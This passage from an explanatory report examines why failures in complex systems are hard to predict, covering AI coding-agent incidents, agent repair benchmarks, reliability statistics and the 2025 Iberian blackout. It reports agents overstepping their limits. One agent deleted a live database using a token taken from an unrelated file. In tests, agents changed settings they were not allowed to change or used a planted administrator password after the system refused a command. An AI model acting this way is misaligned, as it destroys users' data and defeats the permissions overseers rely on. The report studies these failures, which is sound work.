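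The third deletion happened on 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was working on a test version of PocketOS's software for car-rental companies. PocketOS's founder writes that the agent found that its login details did not match and tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). It took an access token from an unrelated file and sent the request to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. Deleting the volume, which held the live database and its backups, took nine seconds.

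Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could delete data. He complains that Railway offered no way to restrict a token. But Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one project or environment, though he admits that the easiest way to create a token gave it full access. Such tokens only partly address the complaint, because they restrict where the holder can act, and Crane also wanted to restrict which actions a token allowed.

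Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours so that users could reverse them, but the agent used an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. Scripts had relied on immediate deletion for years. Railway has since added the same delay to that interface. Railway also kept separate disaster backups, and Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* that it restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane. By then PocketOS's customers had spent a Saturday handing out cars without their recent booking records.

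Crane calls the agent's written explanation a confession. In it, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. This shows that the rules were available to the model when it wrote the explanation. It is weaker evidence of why the agent deleted the volume, because the model wrote the explanation afterwards, in reply to an accusing question from Crane.

### User error or AI error

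AWS had a disputed incident in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. According to The Standard's summary of that report, the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the tools reportedly had an operator's permissions and that nobody had to review their changes.

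Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the same problem could occur with any tool or with manual action. It said the incident briefly interrupted one service, which helps customers track their costs, in one of 39 regions. It also denied the newspaper's claim that a second incident had affected AWS. A spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. But Amazon did not say in its statement how long the interruption lasted or what Kiro changed, so outsiders cannot reconstruct the event as they can Grigorev's.

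Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have caused the same damage, but an agent is likely to cause it sooner if it runs more commands. Suppose that an engineer enters 20 commands a day on a live system, and that one command in 20,000 is a destructive mistake. The engineer will make one about every 1,000 working days, or four years. An agent with the same error rate that runs 1,000 commands a day will make one about every 20 days. Permissions that seemed safe for years can therefore become dangerous when an agent uses them.

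In each of the four cases, changing any one part could have prevented or limited the loss. The AWS row relies on the newspaper's disputed account.

| Case | If the agent had | If the people had | If the system had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Made no changes during the freeze | Kept live data out of the project | Separated live and development databases |
| AWS | Asked before deleting the environment | Given the role fewer permissions | Required a second person's approval |
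| DataTalks.Club | Checked which state file was in use | Read the list of deletions first | Protected the database from deletion |
| PocketOS | Stopped and asked about the mismatch | Not stored a token with full access | Delayed deletions through the older interface |

The label "AI error" leaves out the factors in the last two columns, and "user error" leaves out the agent's choice and much of the system's design. Amazon blamed user error, but it also made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The dispute resumed in March 2026 after several outages of Amazon's shopping site and app. Nolan reports that an internal document first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that its systems had let a user's error have a "broader impact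 than it should have".

### How agents perform on repair work

Publicly reported incidents are cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often agents succeed. In *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026) built 20 repair tasks on working copies of a chat service, an online shop and a business-management package. Each agent had an hour to work, with limited permissions, on a system under continuous traffic. Automatic checks then measured the service for three minutes. They also tested whether the repair survived a restart or a repeat of the fault, and whether the agent had damaged data or changed anything outside the task.

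The researchers ran 3,000 trials with ten combinations of model and harness. The best configuration, which used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 64.3% of its trials. Astra passed 59% when averaged over all its reasoning settings, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54%, and the two weakest models passed 26%. In 448 trials, nearly a quarter of the failures, the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change. (The pass rates in the paper imply about 90 fewer failures than the reported count, which barely affects that share.) Most of these changes were in a different part of the system from the fault.

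Agents carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but 672 of those trials still failed. In about half of these failures, the only problem was that the service had not recovered, for instance because a backlog was still clearing. Most of the others failed a safety check, sometimes because the agent had altered a setting again after correcting it. Agents that made no further changes after a full repair passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made more changes. Some may have continued because the service still looked unhealthy, so the extra changes did not necessarily cause the failures. Like the late sensor in the cooling plant, a backlog that takes minutes to clear means that the readings still show trouble after the right correction. In the eight models with five reasoning settings, more reasoning raised the pass rate only from 39.2% at the lowest setting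 to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost more than doubled.

Fu and colleagues also cite DBA-Bench, a separate database test in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the scenarios and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents using spring 2026 models fixed between 40.4% and 78.5% of an earlier set of 90 problems. They did well on faults in the applications and much worse on some faults elsewhere. In one problem, a brief overload makes requests time out. Each request is then retried up to 30 times, and the retries keep the system overloaded after the original cause has gone, as waiting cars could in the robotaxi queue.

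Ji and colleagues tested how agents respond to vague instructions. They wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, such as deleting an old branch of code, while keeping the system and the correct action the same. Some versions named the object exactly, and others referred to something like "the old one". In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where agents acted, depending on the agent and model, they changed the wrong object or did more than the task required. Unclear targets caused most of the wrong-object changes. Agents were only slightly less willing to act when the wording placed the task on a shared live system. The researchers had switched off requests for confirmation and made many instructions vague on purpose, so these rates do not describe everyday use. Testing also carries risks, as AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that agents under test had reached real outside systems through misconfigured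 test environments.

### What the safeguards cost

With staged permissions, an agent begins with read-only access. Next it proposes changes for a person to carry out, then acts alone on a test copy, and only later makes certain kinds of changes to the live system. Grigorev has gone back to the proposal stage. His agent produces a plan, and he reads it and runs the commands himself, which takes up his time and loses much of the agent's speed.

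Narrow permissions also protect less than they seem to, because an account that must delete rows to do its job can delete the wrong ones. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, tested six small open models on nine database systems. They gave some agents accounts that could delete individual rows but not whole tables. On four systems, including the widely used PostgreSQL and MySQL, this restriction barely changed the loss of original data. It mainly stopped agents from deleting a backup copy stored beside the data.

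The restrictions can also block legitimate work, and an agent may look for another way to finish it. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted accounts, agents used an administrator's password that the researchers planted in the database, mostly after the system refused a command. The PocketOS agent had also found a stored token. Larger models might behave differently, but restricting an agent's account does little good if the agent can read a more powerful credential.

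Reversible actions limit the harm from a mistake that isn't caught. Apache Cassandra, one of the databases in the study, takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and none of its 432 trials with default settings ended in permanent loss. When Kaya and colleagues applied scripted mistakes to four other setups, the vendors' minimum backups recovered all the protected data. But on two of those setups, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

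Keeping changes reversible takes storage, and a delayed deletion frees no space until it happens, which is a problem if the agent's task is to clear a full disk. By 11 p.m., about when Grigorev lost his database, a backup made at 2 a.m. is missing 21 hours of work. Every night he now creates a database from the backup, runs a query to check that it works, and then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. Restoring a backup does not reverse e-mails or payments that an agent has already sent.

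A rate limit on an agent's actions gives people time to notice a mistake before it does much damage. If an agent wrongly deletes 100 files a minute and somebody stops it after half an hour, 3,000 files are gone. A limit of two a minute would reduce that to 60, but a legitimate clean-up of 3,000 files would then take 25 hours instead of half an hour. The same kind of limit could delay an urgent repair during an outage.

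The limit has to cover how much a command would delete, not just the number of commands, because a single request deleted everything at PocketOS. Deletions above a set amount would need a second person's approval. The system would therefore have to work out what a command will delete before running it, which is impossible for many older commands. Terraform can list the resources it is about to delete, so Grigorev could have seen the live database on the list.

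## How far these failures can be predicted, 1993 to 2026

Predictions about whole systems are seldom as exact as Terraform's list of deletions. People who argue over whether an accident was predictable often mean different things by "predictable". An engineer may foresee a type of failure, such as a power cut that overwhelms remote staff, without knowing how likely it is. Insurers know the probability of house fires well but can't say when or where the next one will happen.

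### What a clean record can prove

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count failures, but a safe system provides few or none. Suppose that a system fails with probability p in each trial, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

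(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, a tester can claim only that p is below about 1%.

Some reliability requirements are far stricter than any test can confirm. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines how to demonstrate that the most critical software is reliable enough. A requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some systems prompted this work, according to *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011). By the formula above, confirming this would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

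The 1993 paper also explains how little can be predicted from a record without failures. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before testing, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of running another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running another 1,000 without one.

Running two separately written programs does not avoid the problem. If each fails about once in 30,000 hours, a rate testers could check for each program in about ten years, multiplying the probabilities gives roughly one joint failure in a billion hours. But this assumes the programs do not tend to fail in the same situations, and confirming that would take about as much testing as before.

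Regulators have approved such software anyway. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, the British aviation authority's head of avionics, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the Airbus A320's software. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before the software was in use.

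Cars have a less demanding target, which is the safety record of human drivers. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how far a driverless fleet would have to travel without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. At the US rate of the time, about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it. Waymo's fleet, at four million miles a week, takes about 16 months.

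That makes the test practical, but only if the fleet has no deaths and its software stays much the same throughout. Measuring the death rate to within about 20% would require roughly 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would take 8.8 billion miles, or more than 40 years of driving at Waymo's present pace.

### When the whole fleet has the same bad day

These calculations treat each mile as a separate trial, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions but not for events that affect every car at once. In a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each car might have a one-in-1,000 chance of getting stuck on a given day. If the cars get stuck independently, an average of one will get stuck each day, and ten or more will get stuck on the same day about once in nine million days.

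Now suppose the cars get stuck only during city-wide blackouts, which happen on one day in 1,000 and stop all of them. Each car's chance of getting stuck and the long-run average are the same as before, but about once every three years 1,000 cars are stranded at once.

A company that runs 1,000 cars in one city for a year without trouble learns much less about city-wide failures than about failures of single cars. Its 365,000 clean car-days limit the risk of a single-car failure to about one in 120,000 per car-day. But the cars share the city's power supply, its weather and usually the same software, so the year counts as only 365 trials for a city-wide event. The company can therefore rule out only rates above about one day in 120. If the true rate were one day in 1,000, it would still have a 69% chance of a clean first year.

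More years of data improve this estimate, as do more cities if their blackouts are unrelated, but more cars in the same city do not. A faulty software update sent to every city overnight would still count as one trial, even if the cities' blackouts are unrelated.

### Counting the combinations

Testers can also look for dangerous combinations instead of waiting for them to occur. A system of 20 parts that can each be working normally, working slowly or off has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, joint states. Testing them all at one per second would take about 110 years.

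Testing takes much less work if failures depend on the states of only a few parts. Twenty parts with three possible states each have 1,710 pairs of states (190 pairs of parts × 9 combinations) and 30,780 triples (1,140 × 27). Each test covers 190 pairs of states at once, so a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover every pair, and a few hundred can cover every triple.

Work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) suggests that software failures usually have few triggers. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) covers reported failures in several kinds of software. In a NASA database system, a single factor triggered 67% of the failures, one or two triggered 93%, and up to three triggered 98%. None of the failures in these studies appeared to need more than six factors.

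The oscillation in the cooling plant would be among the triples, since it needed an active controller, an operator correcting by hand and a late reading. But a tester would find it only by listing "operator correcting by hand" as one of the states, and the NIST studies examined software, not the people using it. An operator's state is also harder to define, because it includes much of what happened earlier in the shift. An operator who has just had ten false alarms may respond differently from one who has had none.

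Retraining a controller weakens the evidence further, because the new version may fail on a combination that the old one passed. The tests then have to start again. A list of joint states also leaves out order and timing. Three events can happen in six orders, and the gaps between them may matter as much as the order, as they did in the half hour before the Iberian blackout.

### The grid that passed its check

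On 28 April 2025 more than 50 million people in Spain and Portugal lost power. The blackout is a useful test of prediction because grid operators routinely check in advance whether their system could survive particular failures. An expert panel set up by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, spent ten months investigating it. Investigators did not attribute the failure to a learned controller. The inverters that connect solar and wind plants to the grid are electronic devices that follow programmed rules.

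Spain's check used the N-1 criterion, the same kind of single-loss rule that applied in Ohio in 2003. The Spanish operating rules quoted in *2025-April-28* also cover certain larger losses, such as both circuits of a double line. According to Digital Substation, the operators calculated that the system was N-1 secure throughout the morning. These checks cover the effects of suddenly losing known equipment, but not the effects of dozens of plants each making a small change that the rules allow.

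The trouble involved reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between equipment on an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Producing it raises the local voltage and absorbing it lowers the voltage. A power line does both, as Bialek (2026), in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*, explains. Its net production is roughly

Q = aV² − bI²

where V is the voltage, I is the current, and a and b depend on the line. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power, and the voltage rises.

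Two oscillations disturbed the grid shortly after noon, starting at 12:03 and 12:19. The controls of a renewable plant drove the first. The second was a well-known pattern in which Iberian generators swing against those in eastern Europe. The operators had established methods for damping the oscillations, but most of those methods also raised the voltage.

| Measure | Why it damped the oscillations | Effect on voltage |
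|---|---|---|
| Reconnected ten lines | Strengthened the network | Spread the current over more lines, so they absorbed less reactive power |
| Reduced exports to France | Reduced long-distance flows | Left the lines more lightly loaded |
| Disconnected some shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power | Supported the voltage while it was low | Left less equipment absorbing reactive power afterwards |

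The measures followed a protocol shared by the French and Spanish operators, and they worked. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, shows that the resulting voltages were within the operating range.

From 12:32:00, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 megawatts in less than a minute. Most renewable plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they absorbed less as the voltage was rising. Small solar installations also began to disconnect. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada shut down because of high voltage, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Another 727 megawatts followed at 12:33:16 and 928 in the next two seconds. Each loss further reduced both the absorption of reactive power and the load on the lines. By 12:33:24 the peninsula had separated completely from the rest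 of the European grid.

Conventional power stations should have held the voltage down. Only ten were available, fewer than usual, and several absorbed less reactive power than their instructions required. Spain did not penalise them. Only about 58% of shunt reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and ran out of time.

Protection equipment then disconnected plants that the grid needed. Bialek notes that measured transmission voltages stayed below Spain's limit of 435 kilovolts until 12:33:18, although plants had already been disconnecting for more than 20 seconds. Some plant owners had set their protection to act too early. Even correct settings left little margin, because Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kilovolts and required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage. In Portugal, where the upper limit was 420 kilovolts and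 renewable plants above one megawatt helped to control voltage, no generator disconnected before 12:33:18.

Automatic load shedding, which cuts off customers when generation runs short, also worked as designed. It was the wrong response to high voltage because the customers it disconnected had been absorbing reactive power. Investigators found that blocking it would not have saved the grid.

The failure was therefore largely but not entirely emergent, because some generators and protection settings did not comply with the rules. Checking those settings would have found real faults, but it would not have shown that damping an oscillation at 12:20 could leave the grid more exposed to a drop in solar output at 12:32.

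### How much anyone could have known

Spain had plenty of evidence that its voltage control was weak. EPRI (2025) describes persistent overvoltage, with limits exceeded repeatedly and generators and customers frequently disconnected. It also reports that renewable plants had been required for years to have equipment that could control voltage, but the grid operator was not using it. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, the panel found the root causes remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in south-east Europe. However, the panel had to amend the recommendations from that incident to cover rapid voltage rises, so the earlier investigators had identified the weakness without fully anticipating this cascade.

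Other signs looked minor at the time. According to extracts from the panel's report in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL* (2026), none of the oscillations before the blackout met the threshold for even the lowest level on Europe's scale of grid incidents. Solar output was similar to that of the previous days, when the grid had stayed up. It is therefore hard to argue that anyone should have predicted a blackout at lunchtime that Monday.

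The probability would have been difficult to estimate too. Suppose that each megawatt that disconnects causes, on average, another r megawatts to disconnect. An initial loss of x then grows to

x(1 + r + r² + …) = x/(1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. A loss of 100 megawatts becomes 200 if r is 0.5 and 1,000 if r is 0.9. At 1 or above, the cascade stops only when it runs out of plants or something else intervenes. The risk therefore depends on whether r is just below 1 or just above it, and in Spain that depended on protection settings that nobody had checked systematically. Nearly a year later the panel still could not explain some disconnections, because the owners had no fault recordings, as WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) notes.

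Two more incidents that year support the view that the type of failure was foreseeable even if the date was not. On 18 May, North Macedonia had a blackout after operating its grid above the 420-kilovolt limit, which caused all the transformers between its main networks to disconnect (ENTSO-E, 2026). In July, a broken wire disconnected a line in the Czech Republic. The more serious overloads came a couple of minutes later, after an unexpected drop in generation, according to ENTSO-E's *4 July 2025 grid incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). An N-1 check covers the broken wire but not a seemingly unrelated change that follows it.

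### What trials can reveal

Simulation is the only safe way to test a cascade that could black out a country. The panel's simulations showed that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the Iberian blackout. They also ruled out a popular explanation by showing that more inertia, the steadying effect of heavy rotating generators, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with the rest of the European grid. But the panel ran these simulations after collecting data from the plants. A simulation that assumed every plant followed the rules would have shown some plants staying connected that actually shut down. Engineers can reduce this problem by measuring the plants' actual settings, or by running the model many times with settings that vary as much as real ones do.

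In shadow mode, a new controller receives live data and records what it would do while the old one stays in charge. This can reveal faulty sensors, missing data and strange choices under real conditions, but not a feedback loop that depends on the new controller's actions. In the cooling plant with the late sensor, a shadow controller would have made recommendations to remove 60% of each gap, each of which would have looked sensible. The oscillation would have started only when the plant acted on those recommendations while the operator was still making corrections too.

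Staged deployment does close the loop, but it starts with a few sites or vehicles so that early failures do less harm. However, some failures appear only when the deployment exceeds a certain size. In the earlier robotaxi example, remote staff could answer 20 requests a minute, and each car sent one about every 120 minutes during a blackout. Without the extra requests that waiting cars cause, a blackout at different stages of the rollout would go as follows.

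| Cars in service | Requests per minute | Queue after an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8 | Almost none |
| 2,000 | 17 | Short waits only |
| 3,000 | 25 | 300 |
| 4,000 | 33 | 800 |

A company that came through a blackout with 2,000 cars may not be ready for one with 3,000 if its staff were already working at over 80% of capacity, which it could reasonably overlook if nobody had complained. Each stage of expansion also has to last long enough to include the rare event. If blackouts happen once a year on average, a three-month stage has only a 22% chance of including one, and reaching a 95% chance takes three years.

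Staging a software update also prevents an error in it from stopping every car at once. If a tenth of the fleet receives the new version first, the other nine-tenths provide a comparison under the same conditions.

Emergency exercises can stage rare events deliberately, and they are especially good at revealing problems between organisations, such as an emergency hotline that puts dispatchers on hold. After the Iberian blackout, several attempts to restart parts of the Spanish grid from local power stations failed, and voice communications broke down at some generators and distribution companies. According to Power Magazine, the panel recommended realistic restart tests and joint training at least every three years. Such exercises could have revealed both problems before the blackout. Like Uber's closed-course training, however, exercises reveal little about vigilance, and they cover only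 emergencies that somebody has thought of.

None of these methods provides a reliable probability for the rarest events. Estimates for routine faults are more promising because there are enough faults to count. The panel wants grid operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal operation, which would reveal wrong settings one plant at a time and improve the estimate of r.

### Unforeseeable, or foreseen and ignored

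As with other major accidents, some people called the Iberian blackout unforeseeable and others pointed to earlier predictions of it. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported it as a "perfect storm", and ENTSO-E called it the first of its kind. Red Eléctrica (2026), the Spanish grid operator, also stressed that it was unprecedented, and claimed that the panel's findings cleared the company of causing it, although the panel had expressly declined to assign responsibility.

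The power companies' association blamed the operator, arguing that it had enough conventional plants available to control the voltage and chose not to schedule them, according to Insurance Journal's *Spain Reveals Details of Chain Reaction That Caused Outage* (2025). Red Eléctrica replied that it had assumed in its planning that all generators would meet their obligations, and that the companies' plants had not absorbed the required reactive power. Spain's competition regulator opened proceedings against both sides in April 2026, and Bialek reported no results by August.

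Each side has an interest in its account, and hindsight bias is a more general reason to be careful with warnings found afterwards. It is the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once it is known. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an obscure nineteenth-century war and told some of them how it had ended. Those he told rated that ending as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

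Inquiries add a selection effect. Suppose engineers in an industry write 100 serious warnings in ten years and two come true. Investigators will read those two closely and may never see the other 98. To judge whether managers were careless, they would need to know whether anything distinguished those two from the rest at the time.

Some of these failures followed specific warnings. The memo about Davis-Besse described a sequence that had already happened at a similar reactor, and A300 crews had made control inputs against their autopilots three times before the Nagoya crash. These warnings were much stronger than a general prediction that complex systems fail, which is closer to what Perrow's theory offers. Bialek's forecast is also general. He expects "unknown unknowns" as inverters replace conventional generators and tells readers not to be surprised by another blackout soon, which is probably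 sound advice but does not identify what to fix.

A warning can justify action without an accurate probability. If a repair costs €10 million a year and would prevent a €1 billion accident, it pays for itself whenever the annual chance of that accident is above 1%, so managers do not need to know whether the chance is 2% or 20%. The decision is harder when a repair is expensive and the failure may never happen, and an inquiry should be slower to find fault in those cases.

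By that standard, the case against Spain's voltage arrangements is strong, whoever was responsible for them. The overvoltage was recurring, and Portugal already used its renewable plants to control voltage. France could connect about half its reactors automatically. Bialek thinks most problems of the new grids require research more than new hardware, and Spain's inverters could already do much of what was needed. In October 2025, six months after the blackout, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to control voltage.
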